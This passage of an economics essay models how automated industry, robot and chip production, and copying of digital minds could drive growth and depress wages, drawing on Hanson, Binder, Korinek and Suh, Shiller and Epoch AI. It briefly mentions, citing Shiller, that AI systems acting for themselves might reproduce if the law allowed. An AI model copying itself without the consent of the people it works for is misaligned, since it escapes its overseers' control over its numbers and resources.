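Industry could also grow faster by changing its methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they use costly machines that last for decades. In an economy that doubles every year, what a machine produces decades later is worth almost nothing today, because by then it is a tiny part of total output. Owners would do better with cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also bring back older methods that used many workers and little machinery, like those of a 1947 steel mill, with robots as the workers, and they would no longer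 need offices. Binder estimates that these changes together would cut the doubling time to four to eight months, before accounting for consumption. The gains from cheaper machines are the least certain, since nobody has worked out how flimsy each kind of machine could be.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated a similar speed in 2025, with fully automated factories using current technology able to copy themselves about once a year. They describe an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers and makes them more productive, and a later one, in which microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

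In 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would reproduce itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" factory would dig up lunar soil, run on sunlight and build a second factory in about a year. The group expected it to make most of its own parts but to import light, complicated ones from Earth, including computer chips, which matter most for a population of digital minds.

### Compared with today's growth in compute

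Most of these rates are slower than the recent growth in AI chips. Sales of compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while an industry that doubles every 14 months grows 1.8-fold a year.

Compute can outgrow industry as a whole only while AI takes supplies from other customers. If AI had no more leading-edge wafers to take from around 2029, as estimated earlier, growth in compute sold would slow to 1.3- to 1.7-fold a year. If wafer production instead grew 1.8-fold a year along with the rest of an automated industry, and compute per wafer grew 1.3-fold a year, compute sold would grow 2.3-fold a year. So automated industry would mainly let the number of minds keep growing at about its present pace for much longer.

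The owners could also get a one-time increase in the number of minds by building more computers and fewer machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output, while construction and machinery together account for 37%. Raising data centres' share to 5% would eventually provide about ten times as many minds. But a data centre whose minds don't help to run industry takes resources away from building more machines, which lowers *s* in the growth equation and slows later growth.

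### Robots and factories in 2026

Supply chains still need people at every stage. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for decades, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI has begun to change this. Binder reported in August 2026 that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models could control robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500.

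Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little real work, so buyers mostly wanted them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which factories already rely on, was about 570,000 a year and took eight years to double.

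Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would first need factories, which take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint and at least two years in most Western countries. They would also need more precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry gets any. Denain and Rivière consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

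Governments have forced similar expansions in wartime. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War boom and 2.8-fold a year during it, partly because car factories switched to military work. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but still took four years to become a large industry. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human workers and managers carry out the whole expansion, so their figures describe how the loop might start. Growth would be faster in later years if robots helped build the factories.

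The rest of the economy would also need time to adapt, because it produces too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals to grow at its maximum rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. It measures progress by the output of utilities (mostly electricity), because they are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If owners reinvest half of all output and new capital takes six months to start working, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years.

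These years are counted from full automation, which nobody has achieved. Even if AI and robots could do every job at the start of 2028, the first doubling would come in mid-2032, probably after AI had taken all the wafers it could from other buyers. The number of minds could therefore grow quickly, then more slowly for a few years, and then faster again.

### Hanson's one-month doubling

Hanson (2016) expects much faster growth. *The Age of Em* describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems", whose economy doubles every few weeks, and uses one month as its working figure.

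One of Hanson's arguments comes from history. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years in recent industrial times. Growth became about 250 times faster with the move to farming and 67 times faster with the move to industry. If another transition brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every 3 to 12 weeks. Hanson gives a range of one week to one month, so the result depends heavily on how he measures the earlier periods. Two transitions are also little basis for a forecast, and he calls this evidence a weak clue.

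His other argument is based on 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took just as long to make, or in about five weeks if that half took ten times as long.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Hanson doesn't have it. Caplan's longer review for Econlib lists what could slow growth, including zoning rules, hostile governments, natural resources and any important task that emulations turn out to do badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he accepts that an economy of emulations would grow faster, but only by a few percentage points a year.

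Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seems to agree with the main point, which is that standard economic models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

Binder's results suggest that both economists are far off. Doubling the growth rate would shorten Hanson's 15 years to 7.5, while Binder finds that existing methods allow one to two years, even if people consume part of the output. Caplan didn't calculate how much his bottlenecks would matter. Binder's estimate already includes some of them, such as scarcer minerals, but it leaves out politics, so Caplan could still be right if governments blocked the factories. Hanson's printer calculation includes the time to make the printer's parts but not the mines, smelters and power plants that supply it. Binder includes these and finds that copying takes roughly ten times as long.

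Doubling in a month would require different technology. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series calculated that a machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller, because many processes run faster at a small scale. But he noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions.

### How fast energy can reproduce itself

A solar economy can't grow faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. If making a panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. The shortest possible doubling time is ln 2 times the payback time, or about seven days in this example.

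Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, so they couldn't double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else limited their growth. Doubling every month would require them to generate that energy in 44 days or less.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how far better engineering could shorten the payback time. Much of a modern panel's material helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a thinner system to last one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. It would generate the energy needed to make it in about ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build the panel factories, the system could double every 16 days at best. The shortest doubling times for four such designs remain between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

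Energy therefore doesn't rule out Hanson's one-month doubling time, but the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also warns that chips and robots need much longer supply chains than solar panels and might take longer to reproduce.

### Building and testing

A factory uses up materials and labour for months or years before it makes anything. The third part of the series uses a simple model to show why this matters more when growth is fast. If new capital takes *L* years to start working, and owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, then

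*g = a × e^(−g × L)*

The last term appears because the factories that open today were built from the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller.

| How long a machine takes to produce its own worth | Doubling time with no delay | With a 6-month delay | With an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 days | 1 month | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| 15 months | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |

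A six-month delay lengthens the slower economy's doubling time by about a third, but more than triples the faster one's. For an economy to double every month, builders would have to make factories far more productive and also get them working within days or a few weeks.

The average delay between committing materials and finishing a factory is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, so its average delay was about three months. A leading-edge chip plant takes three to four years to build. Robots could work through the night, and governments could drop permit requirements, but concrete would still need time to harden. A new chip plant also needs many test runs before most of its chips work.

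One reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production could therefore hold back the whole loop. Binder, who had not studied the problem in detail, replied that chips are a small part of industry's capital, so owners could make up for the long lead times by building more plants. That is reasonable for industry as a whole, because most machines don't need the most advanced chips, but it is less reassuring about the number of digital minds. If industry doubled every 14 months, a company starting a three-year chip plant would have to plan for nearly six times the demand there was when construction began. Chipmakers are already wary of gluts and might not take that risk.

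### Tasks that machines can't do

Even if machines do 95% of the work, the remaining 5% can limit how fast output grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that such "weak links" will restrain the growth explosion that some people expect from AI. If making a chip takes a hundred steps and machines can do 99 of them, output still depends on how many people can do the last one.

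Binder replies that automation frees people to do the remaining work. If humans still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. At 14 months per doubling, that would take about five years, giving engineers time to try to automate that task too.

But a retrained shop assistant may not be able to repair a lithography machine. Suppose the remaining task took up half a percent of all work, and only 1% of workers could learn it, including everyone who already did it. The task could then expand only twofold. Weak links therefore limit growth most when they need rare skills. Growth would then slow after one or two doublings, unless machines learned the task or engineers found a way to avoid it.

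### Minerals and land

Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would not slow growth much at first. Copper is the metal most likely to become a problem. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's machines and buildings would mean mining roughly as much again. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, a typical new mine would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, although the wires have to be thicker.

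Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large with current methods would use up most oil reserves. An economy that switched entirely to solar or nuclear power would take about 17 or 18 months to double, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels, before allowing for other mineral costs and construction delays.

Land sets a more distant limit. Solar panels covering all land could supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now, enough for just over eight doublings. An economy that doubled every 14 months would need all that power in about ten years, and one with Hanson's doubling time of one month would need it within a year.

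## When another copy pays for itself, and what that does to wages

Automated factories could build hardware for far more minds, but somebody would have to pay for each one. In his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson worked out when that would be worthwhile, using the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living, which would depend largely on what the copy could earn.

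### The copying condition

A copy that starts with no money has to borrow the price of its hardware. It can support itself if

*expected wage ≥ running cost + loan repayments + the least income it will accept*

Suppose a copy's hardware costs $100,000, paid for with a five-year loan at 10% interest. The copy has to repay about $26,400 a year. Its running cost, which covers electricity, cooling and upkeep, is another $10,000 a year. If the lawyer thinks a copy needs at least $5,000 a year to spend, she will agree to more copies as long as contract lawyers earn more than about $41,400 a year.

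An AI model's owner makes this decision, so the last term disappears. By the earlier, very rough estimate, one digital worker costs about $600 to $700 a year before interest. The owner gains by running another copy whenever its work sells for more than that. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson points out that supply and demand determine the price of work but not whether the workers are slaves or free citizens.

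### Why a few willing minds are enough

Wages would fall even if most lawyers refused to let anyone copy them on such terms, because one upload who accepted low pay could fill thousands of jobs with her copies. Hanson expected such an upload to keep making copies until the wage fell to the lowest she would accept. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one person.

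Wages fall this way only if there are enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. If only one family of copies had a particular skill, it could limit its own numbers and charge more, as a software company without competitors can.

Training costs would also keep some wages up. Hanson told io9 that the wage for each job would fall to the sum of three costs: the rent on the hardware, the cost of training one mind divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive minds to compete. If training costs $1 million, it adds $100 per copy when there are 10,000 copies, but $100,000 per copy when there are ten. Wages would therefore fall furthest in large, standardized occupations.

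The hardware cost can also fall if copies don't rest. A mind that works for 8 hours and rests for 16 needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that runs for one shift and is then ended. Hanson therefore expects most working emulations to be short-lived.

However, a shortage of chips would keep wages from dropping immediately to the cost of making hardware. While chips are scarce, people who want to run copies would bid against each other for them, raising rents until a copy barely breaks even at the existing wage. The chips' owners would then collect most of what the copy earns. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a sudden advance that lets compute do a new set of tasks. At first, compute earns as much as the workers it can replace, and wages fall as more compute is added. Once machines have taken over all of those tasks, additional compute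 raises wages in the remaining human jobs, while the return on compute falls to that of other capital.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to a whole economy. Its output is

*Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ*

*L* is labour, both human workers (*H*) and machine workers. *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital, including education, and *A* is the general level of technology. Each exponent measures how strongly output (*Y*) responds to an input. If labour's exponent, α, is 0.25, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Competition makes employers pay each worker the value of what one more worker would add, so the wage is α × *Y* ÷ *L*.

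The growth rate follows in three steps. In Hanson's notation, ln′*X* is the continuously compounded growth rate of *X*.

1. A computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If its price is *P* and the interest rate is *I*, it must earn (*I* − ln′*P*) × *P* a year to be worth buying. Since prices are falling, ln′*P* is negative, and the faster they fall, the more a computer has to earn relative to its price.
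2. The same computer can run ordinary software or a machine worker. Investors run no machine workers while wages are too low to make them pay. Once they do run some, both uses must be equally profitable, or investors would switch to the better one. The wage then equals what a computer earns, so it falls as fast as computer prices if interest rates are steady.
3. Rewriting the production equation in terms of what each input earns, and taking growth rates, gives

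*(1 − α − β − γ) × ln′Y = ln′A − α × ln′(wage) − γ × ln′P*

Other capital drops out because its return equals the interest rate, which is constant. Before machine workers arrive, wages grow at ln′*Y* − ln′*H*, the growth of output per person. Afterwards, they change at ln′*P*. One formula covers both cases:

*ln′Y = (ln′A + α̃ × ln′H − γ̃ × ln′P) ÷ (1 − β − γ̃)*

Without machine workers, α̃ equals α and γ̃ equals γ. With them, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ, because investors now buy labour at the price of computers.

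Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows 1.5% a year, technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of about 0.35 a year.

| | Top of the fraction | Bottom | Growth rate | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without machine workers | 0.0207 | 0.48 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| With machine workers | 0.1036 | 0.23 | 45% | 18 months |

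The wage equation implies a growth rate for the number of machine minds in this example, though Hanson doesn't give one. The number of workers is α × *Y* ÷ wage. Output *Y* grows at 0.45 a year and the wage falls at 0.35 a year, so the number of workers grows at 0.80 a year and doubles in about 10 months. Income per machine mind halves every two years. After ten years there would be about 2,900 times as many machine workers, earning 90 times as much in total and 1/32 as much each.

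A growth rate of 0.80 means growing 2.2-fold a year. This is slower than the 3.4-fold annual growth in today's capacity to run AI models, because AI's share of investment is rising today but is constant in Hanson's long-run economy.

Machine minds can survive on a shrinking income because their hardware gets cheaper at the same rate. People's food and housing might not get cheaper as quickly, and Hanson warns that wages could fall below what humans need to live on. He calls the result Malthusian, meaning that population grows until income per head falls to subsistence, as economists think happened in most pre-industrial societies.

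### Which assumptions matter most

Hanson assumed that industry can produce computers and other capital instantly and that they never wear out. Neither assumption affects the long-run growth rate in this model. With a constant delay or rate of wear, a computer must earn more relative to its price, so wages are higher, but they still fall as fast as computer prices.

The saving that such growth requires is a bigger problem. If people value consumption the way economists usually assume and discount the future by 2% a year, the interest rate would have to be about 47%, and they would have to invest about three-quarters of what they produced. Binder's doubling times are 14 months if all output is reinvested and 26 months if about half is consumed, which suggests that industry could keep up.

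The growth rate depends far more on computer prices and on how quickly returns diminish. Hanson calculated the output figures in the first, second and last rows of the table, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Assumptions | Output doubles every | Machine workers double every |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main example | 18 months | 10 months |
| Humans keep a fifth of labour's original share of output | 27 months | 13 months |
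| Computer prices halve every four years | 34 months | 20 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 16 years | 16 years |
| α, β and γ are all 20% larger | under 6 months | under 5 months |

Hanson's assumption about prices has held up well, since compute per dollar has recently improved about 1.4-fold a year, which halves the price of compute every two years. But if computer prices stopped falling, the economy would grow no faster than it did before machine workers.

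Growth depends so much on prices because Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77. Doubling workers, computers and other machines raises output by 71%, as if something else, such as land, were limiting production. Hanson chose strongly diminishing returns to keep the estimate conservative. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. In their version of the model, output grows 20% a year if technology improves 1% a year and land receives 5% of income, without any special fall in computer prices.

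Small changes in the exponents therefore change the result enormously. The model shows why wages and growth can move in opposite directions, but Binder's data on real industries are a better guide to how fast an automated economy could grow.

### If some jobs stay human

Customers may want a human to provide certain services, perhaps as a status symbol. In the table's second row, human workers keep 5% of output by providing such services. By Hanson's formula, human wages would first fall by about half over roughly two years, as machines pushed people out of the other jobs. After that, wages would rise with the economy, doubling about every 28 months.

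In another version of the model, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, that advantage is three times as large in a job near the hard end of the range as in one near the easy end. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, computers could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

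Even where machines can do human work, employers may not treat the two as interchangeable. Economists measure how easily firms can replace one with the other using the elasticity of substitution. If it is 3, making machines 1% cheaper relative to people leads firms to use about 3% more machine work relative to human work. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of a larger total and are better off. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, so the elasticity is infinite.

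So far, automation has mostly helped wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. It also finds that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries it studies. This evidence is about partial automation, though, and Hanson also expects wages to rise for a long time before they fall.

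### Where later models disagree

Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In their model, labour is scarce as long as there is plenty of capital for each task that machines can do. As machines become able to do more tasks, owners spread their capital more thinly, and displaced workers crowd into the tasks that are left. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, measured by how much work each can do, labour stops being scarce once machines can do about 91% of all tasks. In one example with strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as machines take on the next tenth of tasks.

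More capital postpones the wage collapse, so the result depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before the end. If automation takes five years instead, wages collapse after about three. The economy then grows 18% a year. That growth rate depends on high investment. People in the simulation save 56% of output, as Latham-Proença (2026) points out in *Catch-up growth after AI*. With output of 0.5 per unit of capital and 10% yearly wear, the growth equation from the previous section gives 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.1 = 0.18.

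After the collapse, wages in this simulation stay flat instead of halving every two years, because the machines that compete with people do not keep getting cheaper. If machines can never do some tasks, wages can recover, and if automation is slow enough, they can rise forever. But in Korinek and Suh's model, if the supply of minerals or land is fixed, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if people always have some tasks left, and growth stops.

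Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as compute grows, but total wages stay above their level before AI. To see why, suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If they produced more there than they earned in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. In a competitive economy, rearranging workers can't raise output, so their wages must already be at least as high as the value of what they would produce in the zone.

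Restrepo's conclusion differs from Hanson's mainly because compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs in Restrepo's model. A unit of compute therefore never loses its value, and neither does the labor of a worker who saves it. In Hanson's economy, computers also need buildings, machines and land, which do not get cheaper as quickly as computers do, so each additional computer is worth less. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for another scarce resource. Land is an obvious candidate, so falling wages remain a serious possibility.

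| Model | What happens to wages | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, machines can do every job | halve every two years | 45% a year |
| Hanson, some jobs stay human | fall by about half, then double every 28 months | 31% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | collapse, then stay flat | 18% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, fixed minerals or land | peak, fall, then stay flat | none |
| Restrepo | total stays above its level before AI | as fast as compute |

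Restrepo's model also gives a rough idea of how long labour's share of income might take to disappear. If replacing each of the world's 8 billion people took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, replacing everyone would take about 400 times the compute of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Even if software could already do every job, those chips could account for only a tiny fraction of the world's income. If total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would take more than six years to reach the amount needed to replace everyone, and longer if each person's work took more compute to replace.

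Trammell and Korinek show that machine workers can eventually become profitable even if they never get cheaper, because economic growth raises wages and makes people more expensive to employ. A slowdown in computing would therefore not necessarily protect wages forever. They also describe how wages can fall while the economy grows. If robots become a better investment, owners spend money on them that would otherwise have bought tools for human workers, who then produce less.

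### How owners get richer while wages fall

Total income can rise while wages fall. In Hanson's main example, output, and with it total income, grows 90-fold in ten years. Suppose a person earns $50,000 from work and $5,000 from investments when machine workers arrive. After ten years, the same job would pay about $1,600, which would be the entire income of someone with no investments. If the person had kept the same share of the world's capital, the investments would bring in about $450,000 a year. Keeping that share would mean reinvesting about three-quarters of the investment income, leaving more than $110,000 to spend.

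Hanson therefore thought that most people could gain from uploads if they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in companies that lend to uploads. Much of the copies' earnings would go towards repaying those loans. But most people's main asset is their ability to work, which is hard to exchange for other assets. Hanson suggested letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. They would have to do this before wages fell, because their future wages would be worth little afterwards.

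*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes a milder version of this split. It models the American economy up to 2030 and doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers as a group earn about the same as they would have anyway. Capital income is 81.4% higher, according to The State of AI.

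The effect on workers depends on their jobs. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations end up 34% higher, because Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics that would let machines compete for those jobs.

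## Whether demand for labor or supply of hardware runs out first

Copies can push wages down only if there is hardware to run them and somebody willing to pay for their work. Either hardware or demand could run out first, and the number of working copies can then grow only if there is more of whichever ran out. Building another chip plant, for example, won't add copies if existing chips are idle for lack of customers.

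### How to tell which limit binds

The rent that customers pay for chips is the clearest sign of whether hardware or demand for labor is running short. Customers bid the rent above what a new chip costs to buy and run when hardware is short, and chip owners lower it to compete for customers when demand is short.

An H100's worth of computing costs about $1.10 an hour, based on the earlier figures for OpenAI's fleet and excluding interest and staff. Electricity accounts for 17 to 31 cents of that.

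| Rent for an H100's worth of computing | What owners do | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Above about $1.10 an hour | Fill every chip and order more | Grows as fast as new hardware arrives |
| Between about $0.25 and $1.10 | Keep their chips running but don't replace them | Steady at first, then falls as chips wear out |
| Below about $0.25 | Switch chips off | Falls at once |

The price of tokens is a less reliable guide, because it also falls when better software gets more tokens out of each chip. In September 2026, companies were paying 41% less per token than in March, according to Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026), a drop that could be mistaken for falling demand. But in the month to early September, the rent of an H100, a chip released in 2022, rose 22% to $3.28 an hour. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes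 the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

### Prices and rationing in late 2026

By this test, hardware was still the binding limit in late November 2026, though a looser one than a few weeks before. A B200 has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so its computing should cost about $2.75 an hour, or $4.80 if the owner borrows at 15% interest. It rented for $9.07, according to an index of completed deals cited in the Chinese news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The margin was thinner on the oldest chips. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

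However, rents had started to fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents chips to other AI companies, cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Small customers had been paying more than Anthropic and Google for the same chips because they had trouble finding any, and the cut removed that premium. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, which is 23% below the market rate but still more than four times the estimated cost.

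People in the industry disagree about whether the hardware shortage will continue or turn into oversupply. A trading head at Goldman Sachs called oversupply the biggest medium-term risk, while Dell's chief operating officer expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Dell sells servers, so that forecast is weak evidence. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, a slower increase than the year before.

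Owners also ration chips in ways that don't show up in rents. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk warned SpaceX's engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting chips that Anthropic and Google would pay billions to rent.

Quotas at peak hours make sense because most business use still follows human working hours. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that companies' token use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, use would be more even. Hardware can therefore run short on a Tuesday afternoon and have spare capacity on a Sunday, so the average number of running copies stays below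 what the chips could support unless owners find other work for the quiet hours.

### Shiller's estimate from uses

Shiller's study, published in January 2026 for the research group Rethink Priorities, expects people's wants to limit the number of digital minds more than chips do. It covers the years to 2050 and counts a narrower class of systems than all running copies. A system qualifies by outwardly showing enough of the five traits that the study scores:

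- goals or interests that stay consistent over time
- a stable and distinctive personality
- the ability to find its way around a physical or digital environment
- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence and mental flexibility

It needn't have all five, and it needn't be conscious. A system that gives intelligent answers but has no lasting goals, perception or personality hardly qualifies, which excludes much of what people use AI for today.

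Shiller considered 17 possible uses, including virtual friends, tutors, office workers, robot nannies, game characters and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. A simulation then drew random values for when a good product would appear, how many people might want it, how quickly it would spread and how many of the products would count as minds. In half the runs for robot pets, for example, nobody ever develops a good one. In the other half, one arrives in about 2028–2032, and 10% to 30% of target customers eventually buy one.

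| Year | Medians added up | Means added up | 97.5th percentiles added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Only the means can properly be added across products. The 91 billion total assumes that every product reaches about the top 2.5% of its possible outcomes at once, which is much less likely than 2.5% unless the products succeed or fail together. Adding medians can give a total that is too low. A product with a 40% chance of selling a billion units has a median of zero, so five such products would add nothing to the total, even though the chance that at least one succeeds is 92% if they are independent. The 1.3 billion total is therefore probably lower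 than the true median.

Virtual friends, assistants and game characters make up most of the median estimates, but office workers, researchers and simulated people make up a much larger share of the mean estimates than of the medians. Shiller thinks companies may well automate office work with specialized tools that have no personality or goals of their own, which would leave few digital minds in offices. If companies use person-like systems instead, there could be billions.

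The simulation leaves out copying that happens without a customer's order. Shiller notes that AI systems acting for themselves might reproduce if the law allowed it, which could lead to very large populations.

### Shiller's estimate from chips

The study's other method starts from hardware. Shiller sets out five scenarios for the world's AI compute in 2050, from 10²³ FLOP/s, if chips and production never improve, to 3 × 10²⁷. The moderate scenario reaches about 3 × 10²⁵. Shiller then assigns digital minds between 0.001% and 10% of the total, most plausibly 0.001% to 0.1%, but admits that these limits aren't particularly principled.

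One benchmark for the compute per mind is Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, which needs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to process 100 tokens a second. Another is the human brain, usually estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Assumptions | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate compute, 0.01% for minds, small model | 44 million | 532 million | 2.3 billion |
| Rather optimistic compute, 0.1% for minds, small model | 508 million | 14 billion | 284 billion |
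| Moderate compute, 0.01% for minds, human brain | 62,000 | 750,000 | 3.3 million |

The top row exceeds the sum of medians in every year, so Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit. The bottom row's 3.3 million is far below 1.3 billion because it assumes that only 0.01% of compute goes to minds, but owners could devote more of their chips to minds if customers paid for it. Running 1.3 billion brain-sized minds all the time would take about 4% of the moderate scenario's compute, or 0.15% if they were active for only six hours a week, like Shiller's virtual friends.

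The conclusion is weaker for the largest populations. Running 91 billion brain-sized minds at once would take nearly three times the total compute in the moderate scenario. Those high totals also include many office workers and researchers, who would have reason to run around the clock. Hardware could therefore easily limit the number of virtual workers, though it is unlikely to limit the number of virtual friends. Shiller replies that strong demand would bring more chips, perhaps $5 trillion worth a year.

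Compute has so far grown at least 2.6-fold a year, faster than in Shiller's moderate scenario, in which it grows about 2.2-fold a year until 2030.

### Epoch AI's estimate of demand

Epoch AI came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold.

The tenfold figure comes from the number of tokens that Google and the whole industry process. All providers handled about 5 billion tokens a second, roughly four times as many as Google. Models read most of these tokens rather than writing them. If they read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 570 million a second. Models running on the GB200 and GB300 chips installed by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion a second for short requests, 35 times as many, but only 500 million for very long ones.

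Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers alone might want. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and nearly half use AI daily. If each of those daily users consumed between Meta's average and Apple's limit, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

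If demand grows tenfold a year and hardware supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year. A 35-fold surplus of hardware would then last a little over three years. Hardware may already be in short supply for programmers' long requests.

The tenfold growth, however, is in tokens that models processed, so capacity measured in tokens must have kept up, through smaller models, better software or busier chips. Some of the growth also comes from agents rereading their own history. The figures are much better evidence of a shortage of large models for long tasks than of a shortage of AI in general. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models that keep improving, while companies pay high prices to use the largest ones for work such as coding.

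### How both can be right

Epoch AI counted tokens for every kind of work over roughly the next few years, while Shiller counted lasting characters, most of them inactive at any given moment, through 2050.

If the 253 million minds in the 2035 row were all virtual friends, each active for six hours a week and writing 35 tokens a second while active, about 9 million would be active at an average moment, and together they would write 316 million tokens a second. The GB200s and GB300s of 2025 could handle that even if every conversation were very long. Evening peaks would require more, but ten years of chip production should easily cover them. Fourteen million programmers at Apple's token limit would use about 13 times as many tokens as all those friends.

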